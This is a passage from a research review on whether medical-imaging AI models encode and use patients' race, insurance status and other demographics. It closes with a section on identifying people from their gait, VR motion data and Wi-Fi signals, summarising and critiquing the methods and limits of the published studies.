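Both accounts are probably partly true, and they overlap. Sicker patients get more bedside X-rays, and a larger body needs a stronger beam, so differences in health or build also affect how staff take the picture. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need images of people from every group taken in the same position with the same settings, along with detailed measurements of their bodies.

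### What a prediction of self-reported race means

None of this shows that race is a biological category. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how others see a person with how the person identifies, and they point out that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. Their models predict the race label in a patient's record. Anything that differs between people with different labels can help with that prediction, including income, diet, working conditions and access to doctors, and some of these leave physical traces. Physical differences, such as in bone density, may therefore have social causes.

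This also means the results may not hold in other countries. People labeled "Black" in Atlanta differ in ancestry and living conditions from those in London, and Lang and colleagues caution against applying findings from one country to another. Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients because the hospitals recorded them inconsistently, and Native American patients because there were too few.

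The social label for race, however, is the right one for studying discrimination. A doctor who treats Black patients worse responds to how they look or identify, not to their genes, which the doctor can't see. Whether disease models treat patients differently because of the racial signal in images is a separate question.

### Insurance status from normal X-rays

If social conditions leave traces in medical images, networks should be able to predict other social facts from them too. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) tested this using American health insurance as a proxy for wealth. They trained networks to distinguish patients with private insurance from those on the public programs, Medicaid and Medicare. Medicaid is for people with low incomes. Medicare covers most people from the age of 65, so the researchers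 excluded patients 65 and older. They also excluded X-rays that showed disease or medical devices, which left 36,255 images from MIMIC-CXR and 6,261 from CheXpert.

The best of three networks predicted insurance status with an AUC of 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. When the researchers assigned the insurance labels at random, the AUC fell to about 0.50, which is chance level. The scores are far below those for race and too low to predict an individual's insurance reliably, but they are still surprising because the X-rays were normal.

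Insurance status varies with race, so the networks might have been inferring insurance from race. When Chen and colleagues tested this, models given only a patient's age, race and sex scored at most 0.59. A network trained only on White patients scored 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR, almost the same as before, and 0.65 on CheXpert, where it had far fewer training images. This is good evidence that the networks don't rely mainly on race. Age is harder to rule out, because the researchers sorted it into three broad bands, one of them 50 to 64, and an X-ray may reveal it more precisely.

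They used the same kind of nine-square grid as Gichoya and colleagues to find where the signal was. The network they chose for this scored 0.67 on whole images and between 0.65 and 0.67 with any one square blacked out. With only one square visible, it scored from 0.59 for the bottom right to 0.64 for the top left. The information is therefore spread across the chest, with somewhat more of it in the upper two thirds.

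Chen and colleagues suggest that stress, nutrition and poor access to care shape the body over time and leave faint marks on bones, blood vessels and soft tissue. They concede that hospital equipment and practice could also contribute, but argue that these can't fully explain the result, because it was strongest on MIMIC-CXR, whose images all come from one hospital.

This argument is weak because images from a single hospital can still differ in ways related to insurance. A hospital has several X-ray machines and images some patients in bed and others standing, and people with different insurance may arrive through different departments. The study included both kinds of frontal view. MIMIC-CXR also supplied almost six times as many training images as CheXpert, which could explain the better score without physiology. Chen and colleagues also did not report testing a network trained at one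 hospital on images from the other, and that kind of test gave Gichoya and colleagues their best evidence that their networks weren't relying on quirks of one hospital's images.

People under 65 qualify for Medicare mainly through long-term disability or kidney failure, so combining them with Medicaid patients creates a public insurance group that is probably less healthy, as well as poorer, than the private one. Patients whose chest X-rays show none of the listed diseases can still be unwell. The networks may therefore have learned partly to recognize chronic illness rather than poverty.

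### Demographics from pathology slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue and do not expect a slide to reveal who the patient is. In December 2025, a team led by Kun-Hsing Yu at Harvard Medical School published a study of four AI models for this task, covering 20 types of cancer. According to the school's own account, Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, the models could infer demographic information from the slides. They were also less accurate for some groups of patients in about 29 percent of the diagnostic tasks.

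The team offers three explanations for the disparities. Some groups supplied fewer slides for training. Some cancers are more common in certain groups, so the models train on more examples of them from those groups. And the models may detect the effects of genetic mutations that are more common in some groups, and treat them as signs of a type of cancer. A training change called FAIR-Path rewards a model for separating types of cancer and for giving less weight to differences between groups of patients. Caruso reports that it reduced the disparities by about 88 percent.

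Yu attributes the errors to the models' reliance on demographic patterns. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) points out that neither unequal accuracy nor a model's ability to predict a patient's demographics is enough to show such reliance. It also notes that the demographic information may come from something other than the tissue.

The racial signal in pathology slides may come from the hospital that prepared them. Laboratories prepare, stain and scan slides differently, and *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* shows that networks can recognize which hospital sent a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas, a widely used public collection, even after the colors are standardized. If hospitals serve different populations, a network can predict a patient's race from the hospital's staining.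 When the researchers put each hospital's slides in either the training data or the test data, but not both, predictions of demographic, clinical and genetic features became consistently less accurate. The drop was small for most features, so the hospital's signature accounted for only part of what the networks had seemed to learn from the tissue.

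## Whether disease-detection models use the race they encode

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that networks for reading chest X-rays were more likely to classify a sick patient as healthy if the patient was Black, Hispanic, female, under 20 or insured through Medicaid. Together with *Reading Race*, published the same year, this finding suggested that the networks miss disease more often in Black patients because they recognize these patients' race and score them differently. A probe cannot settle whether this is true, because it can show that a network encodes race but not that the network uses race to detect disease.

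### Sick patients whom the models called healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained the same type of network on MIMIC-CXR, on CheXpert, on a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on all three combined (707,626 images). They studied the target "no finding," which means that the radiologist's report mentions none of the listed diseases. Their "underdiagnosis rate" is the false positive rate for this target, the share of sick patients whom the model labels healthy. They used one cut-off score for all patients.

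Only the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, included patients' race and insurance, so the finding about race came from one hospital. The networks also underdiagnosed women and younger patients more often in CheXpert, but in the NIH collection men and patients over 80 had the highest rates of underdiagnosis. The NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses that its researchers are studying, and the test set had few patients over 80. Patients in two under-served groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women.

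The groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that noise alone can't explain this, because a model that was just less accurate for Black patients would make more errors of both kinds. The argument is sound, but it doesn't explain why the scores for these groups lean toward "healthy." One possible cause is the labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports. If radiologists had missed disease more often in these groups, a model could learn to do the same.

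*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a similar pattern in CheXzero, a newer model that learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without disease labels. On 666 images from CheXpert, the share of sick patients that CheXzero missed varied more between demographic groups than the share that three radiologists missed. The comparison by race is fragile because only about one in twenty CheXpert images shows a Black patient, so a test set of this size would contain only a few dozen. Some of the published p-values are also below 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is impossible for 666 images, probably because the test treated resampled copies of the data as new observations. A probe predicted race from CheXzero's internal representations with an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients. The study suggests that this encoding could explain the missed diagnoses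 but does not show that it does.

### Why a successful probe does not prove use

Glocker and colleagues call the usual probe test SPLIT, for "supervised prediction layer information test." They used it to read race from four encoders, two of which had never seen an X-ray. These are the AUCs on CheXpert:

| What the encoder had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
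| Disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A probe can predict race as well from a network trained on everyday photographs as from a disease model, even though the first network cannot have learned any link between race and disease. Most of the signal remains even when the encoder has random weights. Results for sex were similar, with AUCs above 0.90 for all the trained encoders. Glocker and colleagues compare SPLIT to a medical test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. A high score is therefore not evidence that a model uses the attribute, although a low score would be evidence that it does not.

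They explain the problem with three scenarios that use the colored shapes from the first section. Suppose a network has learned to tell blue from orange.

- **Scenario A:** Color depends on one entry of the representation and shape on another. The network needs only the color entry, so a probe for shape fails.
- **Scenario B:** Color depends on the sum of two entries and shape on their difference, as in the earlier example. A probe for shape succeeds, although the network does not use shape.
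- **Scenario C:** Nearly all the crosses are blue and nearly all the circles orange, so the same combination of entries separates both. Anything that changes the shape information also changes the color prediction.

SPLIT distinguishes A from B and C but cannot distinguish B from C. If color stands for disease and shape for race, C is the only case where the model uses race.

To find out which scenario applied, Glocker and colleagues first checked whether the error gaps came from the mix of patients. Black patients in CheXpert were on average five to eight years younger than the others, and fewer of their images showed fluid around the lungs. The researchers therefore redrew the test set at random, with repeats, so that the racial groups had the same size, age distribution and disease rates.

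The redrawing removed most of the gap for "no finding." The false positive rate for Black patients fell from 23 to 20 percent on CheXpert, the same as for White patients. On MIMIC-CXR it fell from 25 to 21 percent, compared with 20 percent for White patients. Since this rate is calculated only from sick patients, the redrawing must have worked mainly by changing which sick patients were included. Much of the gap that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found may therefore reflect the ages and illnesses of the patients in each group. The gap would still be harmful, because a hospital has to treat the patients who come. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that a group is still at a disadvantage if a model misses its illnesses more often because those illnesses are less common.

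For fluid around the lungs, the gap between Black and White patients remained after the redrawing. On CheXpert, the model found 72 percent of cases in Black patients and 78 percent in White patients, with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.87. On MIMIC-CXR, it found 80 percent of cases in Black patients and 85 percent in White patients. Its false positive rates were lower for Black patients in both collections.

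We would expect this if the models used race as a hint about how common the condition is. In CheXpert, fluid appears in 41 percent of White patients' images and 33 percent of Black patients' images. In MIMIC-CXR, the figures are 27 and 16 percent. A network that could recognize race might reduce its average error by slightly lowering every Black patient's score. It would then raise fewer false alarms about Black patients but miss more of those who are ill.

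But another experiment by Glocker and colleagues counts against this explanation. They tested each hospital's model on the other hospital's images. Rates of fluid differed less by race at Stanford, so the Stanford model should have learned a weaker link between race and fluid. Yet on the Boston images it had false positive rates of 22 percent for White patients and 14 percent for Black patients, almost the same as the Boston model's 22 and 15. The gap depended more on the test images than on the training data.

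Finally, Glocker and colleagues examined the representations by finding the directions in which the numbers vary most. In the disease model, the main direction separated sick patients from healthy ones, and plots of the data showed no visible pattern by race. They also trained a model to predict disease, sex and race together. Its first direction mainly reflected sex, its second disease, and its third and fourth race, which suggests scenario B. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a prediction layer can combine all the directions. Statistical tests did find that the disease model's scores for fluid were distributed differently for Black patients. Glocker and colleagues conclude that they have no strong evidence that the disease model uses race, but that they could have missed a weak connection.

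### Turning the encoding up and down

A more direct approach is to change how strongly a model encodes an attribute and see whether its errors change too. Brown and colleagues call this shortcut testing. They did it for age and fluid around the lungs as follows:

1. They gave the encoder two prediction layers, one for the disease and one for age.
2. They multiplied the age layer's influence on the encoder during training by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the encoder keep more information about age, and a negative one makes it discard some.
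3. They trained 125 models, using 25 factors and five random starting points for each.
4. They froze each encoder and probed it for age. The possible range ran from an average error of 6.4 years, for a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, for always guessing the average age.
5. They measured how each model's errors varied with age.
6. They calculated the correlation between the results of the last two steps across the models.

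For the fifth step, they fitted one curve to the patients with the disease and another to those without it, each showing how the chance of a positive prediction changes with age. They then averaged the steepness of the two curves, ignoring the signs, to get a number s. Over an age difference of Δa years, the odds of a positive prediction change by a factor of about

e^(s·Δa).

If s is 0.02, for example, ten years of age change the odds by a factor of e^0.2 = 1.22, or 22 percent.

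Brown and colleagues ran the fluid test on the original NIH data and on the two altered versions described in the first section, in which they had strengthened or evened out the link with age. They also tested race in a model for enlarged hearts and age in a model for skin conditions.

| Target and attribute | Data | Correlation | Shortcut detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, age | Original: patients with fluid 3 years older on average | −0.224 | Yes, weak |
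| Fluid, age | Link strengthened: 11 years older | −0.668 | Yes, strong |
| Fluid, age | Link evened out | 0.116 | No |
| Enlarged heart, race | CheXpert, Black and White patients | 0.469 | Yes |
| Acne, age | Skin images: patients with acne 19 years younger | −0.177 | No |

The correlation is negative for age and positive for race because more encoding means a smaller error in guessing age but a higher AUC for race. In both cases, models with more encoding had larger error gaps.

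The result for enlarged hearts is the most direct evidence that a chest X-ray model can use race. When the researchers changed how strongly the encoder represented race, the error gap between Black and White patients tended to change too. Some of the altered models were as accurate as the original and had a smaller gap, so the original had gained little from the racial information. But the test covers only one condition at one hospital, and it can detect a shortcut without measuring how much of the gap the shortcut causes.

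Changing the acne model's encoding of age had no consistent effect on its error gap, despite strong signs of a shortcut. Acne is much more common in the young, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53 percent per decade of age. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including too few examples of the condition as it appears in some patients and labels of uneven quality. The evidence is less clear-cut than the table implies, because the correlation for acne (p = 0.075) is close to the one for fluid in the original data (p = 0.016), though they fall on opposite sides of the conventional limit of 0.05. A weak age shortcut in the acne model remains possible.

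A more general weakness of the method is that a network that has to discard information about age may also lose information about disease, because illness and age affect some of the same features of an image. Brown and colleagues limited this problem by excluding models with a disease AUC below 0.8.

### When stronger encoding goes with larger gaps

For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four targets, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings of each method and three random starting points. For each model, they compared a probe's AUC with the error gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model missed illness. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding," 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lungs.

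This seems to contradict Brown and colleagues, who found that the strength of encoding is a poor guide to fairness, but the two groups made different comparisons. Yang's group compared models trained on the same images, so the link between age and disease was fixed. A network that keeps more information about age can use that link more, and its errors vary more with age. Brown and colleagues compared models trained on different versions of the data. In the version where they had evened out the link, information about age was little help in detecting disease, however strongly a network encoded it.

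A probe score can therefore help developers choose between versions of a model trained on the same data, but they cannot use it to determine whether a particular model is fair. Even within one dataset, the correlations are weaker evidence than shortcut testing that a model uses what it encodes. Two of the six training methods deliberately remove information about the group, and a method can reduce both the encoding and the error gap without the weaker encoding causing the smaller gap.

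Several of the methods reduced the error gaps on new patients from the same hospital with little loss of accuracy. For enlarged hearts, the rate of missed cases under ordinary training differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some methods closed that gap at a similar AUC. However, among models that predicted "no finding," those with smaller error gaps had larger differences between groups in how well the predicted probabilities matched the true frequencies.

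The improvement often failed to carry over to other hospitals. For 16 combinations of target and attribute, Yang's group checked whether the models with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere. The relationship was reversed in five combinations and weak in three more. In one example, a model trained at Stanford to predict "no finding" had nearly identical false positive rates for men and women there. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which created a gap between them.

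Developers who have data from only one hospital may do better to choose the model that encodes the least about an attribute. Across 42 combinations of outside collection, target and attribute, such models had smaller error gaps on average than those chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. This suggests that reducing the encoding can be useful, even though encoding an attribute doesn't prove that a model uses it. But only one of the five outside collections records race, so most of this evidence is about age and sex.

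### Equal ranking, unequal errors

A model can have the same AUC for two groups even if it makes different errors in each. Suppose a model's scores for healthy people in group A follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Healthy people in group B score 0.3 higher on average, with the same spread. In both groups, ill people score 1.5 higher on average than healthy people. The model flags everyone who scores above 0.84.

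| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, healthy | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average score, ill | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 29% |
| Share of ill people flagged | 75% | 83% |

The AUCs are equal because the distance between healthy and ill people is the same in each group. The false positive rates differ because the cut-off is 0.84 above the healthy average in group A but only 0.54 above it in group B. Group B gets more false alarms but fewer missed illnesses, so it is not clear which group is worse off. If the target is "no finding," a higher score means "healthier," and the same shift gives group B more missed illnesses and fewer false alarms, which is the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found.

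In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested how common this situation is. They paired each of nine publicly available encoders with each of 13 chest X-ray findings to make 117 models. Each model applied a simple classifier to the encoder's frozen representations, with a cut-off chosen to catch 80 percent of positive cases. For each model, they took the difference between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values. This difference is almost always above zero, even when a model treats the groups alike, so the researchers resampled the patients to estimate how large it would be by chance.

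Within each hospital, AUC did not differ significantly by race, in the statistical sense, for any of the 117 models. False positive rates did differ significantly, in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In Boston, the typical model gave the group with the highest rate 12 more false positives per 100 images without the finding. The difference at Stanford was 6.

When Lotfinia and colleagues analyzed all the patients together, 40 models did show a significant racial difference in AUC. The hospitals have different racial mixes, so a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between races.

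The test found no significant difference in AUC between groups, but it could have missed differences of several hundredths, so the models may not rank all groups equally well. Lotfinia and colleagues checked their test's sensitivity by shuffling the race labels and adding noise to one group's scores. When the noise produced a typical AUC difference of 0.042, the test detected it only 25 percent of the time. When the typical difference was 0.078, the test detected it 64 percent of the time.

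Racial groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings, as in the example. In Boston, the same group had the fewest false alarms and the most missed findings in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the typical model raised 13 false alarms per 100 images for Hispanic patients and 28 for White patients, but it found 50 percent of the true cases in Hispanic patients and 70 percent in White patients. This evidence is weaker than the result for false alarms because no model had a significant racial difference in the share of cases it found, and all the models were tested on the same patients.

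Changing the encoder made little difference. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more encoders with various methods, some of them on equal numbers of images from each racial category. They also used an encoder with random weights. With that encoder, the false positive rates differed significantly for all 13 findings, and the typical difference within a hospital was 9.3 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for the public encoders. The gap therefore does not depend on what an encoder learned in training.

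That does not rule out the use of race, because Glocker and colleagues could predict race even from the output of an encoder with random weights. The classifiers on top of that encoder still learned from real disease labels, and could have picked up a link between race and disease from them. A model that used race as a hint would produce a shift in scores, but other differences between groups of patients can also cause one. Age and the position in which staff take the X-ray do not seem to fully explain it. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age with the same view at the same hospital, 88 of the 117 models still had significantly different false positive rates.

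Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining the cut-off before retraining a model. In the example, raising the cut-off for group B from 0.84 to 1.14 would give both groups the same error rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had objected to separate cut-offs because the clinic would have to know each patient's group, and self-reported race has unclear boundaries. They also objected that small groups supply too little data to set a reliable cut-off, and that combining attributes multiplies the number of cut-offs. Equal false positive rates can also leave the rates of missed illness unequal if the two groups' scores differ by more than a shift. Lotter avoided some of these problems by setting a separate cut-off for each X-ray view. Lotfinia and colleagues report that this reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis.

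### Taking race out, or changing it

Another way to test whether a model uses race is to remove the racial information and see how its predictions change. Kim and colleagues did this for race, as well as for sex and heart failure (described in the first section). Probes distinguished Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83, but subtracting race by the same linear method lowered the disease classifiers' AUC by only 0.0015. Race had the 14th-largest effect of the 24 attributes.

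The strength of an attribute's association with a finding in the patients' records predicted that effect much better than how well a probe could read the attribute. It explained about half of the variation in the effects. Age mattered more than sex, although the encoders represented both strongly, because older patients have more of the conditions in question.

Kim and colleagues also found that subtracting race barely changed the difference in AUC between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. Subtracting heart failure and an irregular heartbeat instead raised it to 0.079. They conclude that the differences in performance do not come from a linear use of race. The comparison is less informative than it seems, because their measure, the highest AUC among four groups minus the lowest, includes chance differences. Lotfinia and colleagues estimated that chance alone typically produces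 a difference of 0.046 between four racial groups in the same Boston collection. Some of the 0.071 is therefore probably noise, which no method of removing race could reduce.

The AUC is also the wrong measure for detecting the kind of gap that Lotfinia and colleagues found. Suppose that group B in the example makes up a fifth of both the healthy and the ill people. The AUC for everyone together is then 0.854. If removing race also removed the shift of 0.3, the difference in false positive rates would disappear, but the overall AUC would rise only to 0.856, and the AUC within each group would not change. Kim and colleagues' results are good evidence that the classifiers do not need race to rank patients accurately, but they do not show that race plays no part in who falls above the cut-off.

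The experiment has two further limits. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifiers after the subtraction, so the classifiers could have learned to use similar information in place of what was removed. A more flexible network could also still predict race from the altered representations, with an AUC of 0.91. When the researchers used a method that also removes some nonlinear information, race and sex still had the smallest effects of the five attributes they tested. These findings all concern frozen encoders, but hospitals often use models whose encoders have been trained further.

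Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, changed the image instead of the representation. They trained an image generator to separate the racial information in a chest X-ray from everything else, and to redraw the X-ray as if the patient belonged to another racial group. They then ran both versions through a disease classifier. If its predictions differ by more than chance would explain, the classifier depends on whatever the generator changed. This test is close to the definition of use, provided that the generator changes only race.

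Ma and colleagues could check the method fully only on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. It flagged 96.1 percent of the classifiers that depended clearly on the attribute and 22.0 percent of those that depended on it little or not at all. For real X-rays, the corresponding figures were 96.3 and 15.3 percent on CheXpert and 95.7 and 14.7 percent on MIMIC-CXR. However, the true dependence of these classifiers on race is unknown, and the researchers estimated it with the same image generator that the method uses. The figures for real X-rays therefore partly measure the method's consistency with itself.

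A race classifier labeled 89 to 94 percent of the generated images as the intended race, so the generator does change the racial signal. It is harder to establish whether the generator leaves the signs of disease unchanged. If Black patients at a hospital have fluid around the lungs less often, a generator may learn to remove a little fluid when it redraws a White patient as Black, and even a disease classifier that ignored race would then change its prediction.

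False alarms are a problem for other methods too. *ShortKit-ML* compares 13 ways of detecting shortcuts in representations of chest X-rays. Three of them always reported a shortcut in data that contained none. The paper recommends looking for agreement between methods.

### Where the evidence agrees

By that standard, models that detect fluid around the lungs are the most suspect of using race. The error gap remained after Glocker and colleagues matched patients for age and disease. Yang's group found that models with more racial encoding had larger gaps for this condition. In Ma and colleagues' tests, no classifier for it was nearly independent of race on either hospital's images. The main evidence against the models using race is that the gap hardly changed when Glocker and colleagues swapped the training data, and that Kim and colleagues' classifiers lost almost no accuracy without race.

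For enlarged hearts, shortcut testing gives better evidence than any of these, but only at Stanford. For "no finding," where the debate began, differences in age and disease explain much of the racial gap, and no experiment has shown that encoding race causes the rest.

Researchers have firmly established that disease models encode race, that this alone reveals almost nothing about whether the models use it, and that models with similar AUCs across racial groups often make different errors for those groups at a shared cut-off. They have not established how much of that difference comes from race itself. Shortcut testing could help answer this if researchers varied how strongly models for several conditions encode race, matched patients within each hospital, and measured errors at the cut-off a clinic would use.

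## Identity read from the way people move

Radiologists can't see race in an X-ray, but people can often recognize a friend by the way the friend walks. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, recount a 1977 experiment with six participants in which people saw only eight moving points attached to a friend's body. They named the right friend 38 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. Computers can now do this with far larger groups, using several kinds of recordings:

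- **Video.** Software cuts the walker out of each frame and keeps the silhouette. In *BarbieGait* (2026), a silhouette is only 64 by 44 pixels, and the network trains on 30 of them per walk.
- **Phones and watches.** An accelerometer measures changes in speed and a gyroscope measures rotation, often about 50 times a second.
- **Virtual-reality headsets.** The system tracks the position and angle of the head and both hands, which gives 18 numbers at least 60 times a second.
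- **Wi-Fi.** A body absorbs and reflects radio waves, so a receiver can measure how a person changes the signal.

Some of the identifying information in these recordings comes from the body. Arm length limits how far a hand can reach, and build affects the rhythm of a walk. In *Mobile Sensor Data Anonymization*, Malekzadeh, Clegg and colleagues (2018) compared three walkers and found longer intervals between strides in the heavier ones, though three people are too few to establish a pattern. The rest comes from habit. Nair and colleagues plotted how five players of the same game swung at the same two targets, and each player's hand took a visibly different path.

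### From a walk to a name

A gait recognizer identifies people by how they walk. An encoder turns a sequence of the walker's silhouettes into a representation, z, and the system chooses the known person i whose stored representation gᵢ has the smallest distance ‖z − gᵢ‖. Engineers train the encoder to produce similar representations for walks by the same person and dissimilar ones for walks by different people. To add a person, they only need to store another representation. The usual score is the share of test walks that the system matches to the right person.

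Many studies of headsets, phones and Wi-Fi use a simpler design, a classifier with one output for each known person. It can't identify anyone else unless engineers retrain it.

Gait recognition systems that use silhouettes can draw on body shape as well as movement. *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026) compares methods on CCPG, a collection of videos of 200 people who change clothes between walks. SkeletonGait (2024), which uses joint positions, identified the person in 51 percent of the walks, compared with 65 percent for GaitSet (2019), which uses silhouettes. Joints are hard to locate in video, which may explain some of the difference, but body shape probably matters too.

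### Fifty-five thousand players

Nair and colleagues tested identification from movement on a far larger group than anyone before them. They obtained 2.7 million recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game in which players slice approaching blocks in time to music. Players in more than 40 countries had uploaded the recordings to a public scoreboard.

For each block, the researchers calculated 232 numbers. Most are averages, extremes and similar summaries of how the head and hands moved in the second before the cut and the second after it. Another 22 describe the block and the cut. The researchers then trained sets of decision trees to identify the player from these numbers, using five minutes of play per person. They did not give the model the player's country, headset type or game settings.

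The model identified the right player 48 percent of the time from two seconds of play, 73 percent from ten seconds and 94 percent from 100 seconds. Guessing would succeed about 0.002 percent of the time. The test recordings almost always came from different days than the training recordings.

Identifying one person among 55,541 takes log₂ 55,541 ≈ 15.8 bits of information. Nair and colleagues estimate that the eight most important features, which mainly reflect height and arm length, provide about 12 bits. That is enough to distinguish 2¹² = 4,096 people, so about 14 players in this group would share each combination of measurements. The model must therefore have used other information too. The researchers calculate that movement accounted for 74 percent of the information the trees gained and fixed body measurements for 23 percent. This division is rough because a hand's average position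 during a swing depends on both arm length and habit.

The model identified players with at least 100 recordings more than 99.5 percent of the time, even though it trained on the same amount of data for each player. Nair and colleagues suggest that practice makes a player's movements more repeatable. They caution that the result may not hold in other applications, since some of the features are specific to slicing blocks.

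### People who carry no device

Wi-Fi can identify people who are not wearing or carrying a device. Modern routers aim their signals at the devices they serve. To do this, a router sends a test signal, and each device broadcasts a compressed report of how the signal arrived. The reports are unencrypted, so anyone in range can record them with an ordinary Wi-Fi card. Someone who walks between the router and a laptop changes the laptop's reports.

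*BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) used these reports to identify people in a laboratory in Karlsruhe. The researchers recorded 197 people in November 2024 and obtained usable reports for 161, each of whom walked through the room about 40 times at a normal pace. A network trained on 80 percent of the walks identified the right person in 99.5 percent of the rest, compared with 0.6 percent for guessing. It still identified people reliably when they walked fast or carried a backpack or a crate, although it had trained only on normal walks.

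The researchers were concerned that the network might be recognizing the state of the room at a particular time. They gave it recordings of the empty room made just before each participant came in, and it matched only 2.3 percent of them to the people recorded before or after. The network is therefore unlikely to have relied on the room, but it could still have relied on clothes and shoes. Participation took up to an hour, so each person's training and test walks were probably recorded in one visit and in the same outfit. The participants also wore no baggy clothes, skirts or heels, which the researchers say may have made identification look easier than it is.

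In *ARGUS*, Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues (August 2026) showed that Wi-Fi identification doesn't require walking. They used more detailed signal measurements of 154 people who mostly held still in a small room. Their network identified the right person 79 percent of the time from six seconds of data and 85 percent from a minute. Guessing would again be right 0.6 percent of the time. But 62 percent of the network's errors on the six-second recordings named someone with an adjacent participant number, compared with 1.3 percent expected by chance. If the numbers follow the order of recording, the network may partly be detecting when a recording was made. Bhatia and colleagues recommend randomizing the order or testing on additional sessions.

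### Where accuracy falls

Systems usually score high only when the test conditions resemble the training conditions. *Identity World Model* (2026) and *MHRGait* (2026) report results for Gait-X, a 2025 system that uses color video. The table compares these results with those of other systems.

| System | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gait-X, trained on CCPG | 82% after a full change of clothes, on CCPG | 28.5% with coats, on another collection |
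| System of *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* | 91% for normal walks | 64% after a change of clothes, 28% at night |
| Network of Todt and colleagues | 99.5% with the antenna in the same place | Under 5% with the antenna elsewhere |
| Network of Bhatia and colleagues, on six people | 95% in the same rooms | 14–28% in a new room |

The last row comes from a separate dataset in which the network had to get right which of six people were present.

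Clothing has long been a weakness of video systems, and *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) calls it one of the field's biggest bottlenecks. On CASIA-B, an older collection of 124 people, GaitSet identified 70 percent of walkers in coats in 2019, and a version of the 2026 paper's system identifies 90 percent. In *MHRGait*, adding estimates of joint movement to the silhouettes raised average accuracy on CCPG from 83 to 90 percent and accuracy at night on SUSTech1K, a collection of 1,050 people, by 28 points. These are among the best results of 2025 and 2026, but they don't show that the problem is solved. The system in *BarbieGait* scored 94 percent on one collection with changes of clothing and 60 percent on another.

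Changing rooms or moving the antenna disrupts identification by Wi-Fi more than a change of clothes disrupts identification by video, because the Wi-Fi signal depends on every wall it bounces off. Identification by headset depends less on the surroundings, although Nair and colleagues found that players with more precise tracking equipment were easier to identify. A headset's tracking errors might also help identify its owner, even without the name of the headset model.

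Few studies test identification across days. Nair and colleagues describe a 2019 laboratory study that recorded 22 people in two sessions and identified them with at most 40 percent accuracy. Their own result was much better and shows that movement can identify people over longer periods, at least when everyone does the same practiced task. Nobody has shown this for the Wi-Fi reports used by Todt and colleagues, who list long-term robustness as an open question.

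Testing on small groups also makes identification look easier. Only one of the 24 earlier Wi-Fi systems that Todt and colleagues list tried to distinguish more than 50 people, and *WhoFi* (2025) used recordings of 14. Most of these tests also include only people the system was trained on. When Bhatia and colleagues left 31 people out of training, the network's confidence separated known people from strangers with an AUC of only about 0.75. Such a system could therefore easily identify a passerby as someone else.

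### Activity models that also encode the wearer

Engineers trained all the systems above to identify people. Fitness and health applications instead recognize the wearer's activity, such as walking or sitting. In *Privacy Issues Regarding the Application of DNNs to Activity-Recognition using Wearables*, Iwasawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2017) found that the features ordinary networks learned for three activity-recognition tasks also distinguished strongly between users, although the training rewarded only correct activities.

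Iwasawa and colleagues then tried to keep the wearer's identity out of the representation with adversarial training, the method that Song and Shmatikov later applied to faces. They report that this suppressed the information about users without significantly reducing the model's accuracy in recognizing activities.

Malekzadeh and colleagues tested how well raw motion recordings identify people. They asked 24 people to walk, jog and climb stairs with an iPhone in a front trouser pocket, and kept only the magnitude of the acceleration and rotation. A network trained to name the person from 2.56 seconds of this data was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for guessing. This shows that the data can identify people, but not that an activity model encodes their identity.

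Another part of their study, which used an autoencoder, comes closer to showing unrequested learning. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a recording into a few numbers and reconstructs the recording from them, without needing names or activity labels. When the researchers plotted the compressed recordings of people jogging, recordings from different people formed separate clusters. The evidence is only a plot, with no probe score, but it suggests that a network can encode identity simply because identity helps describe a movement.

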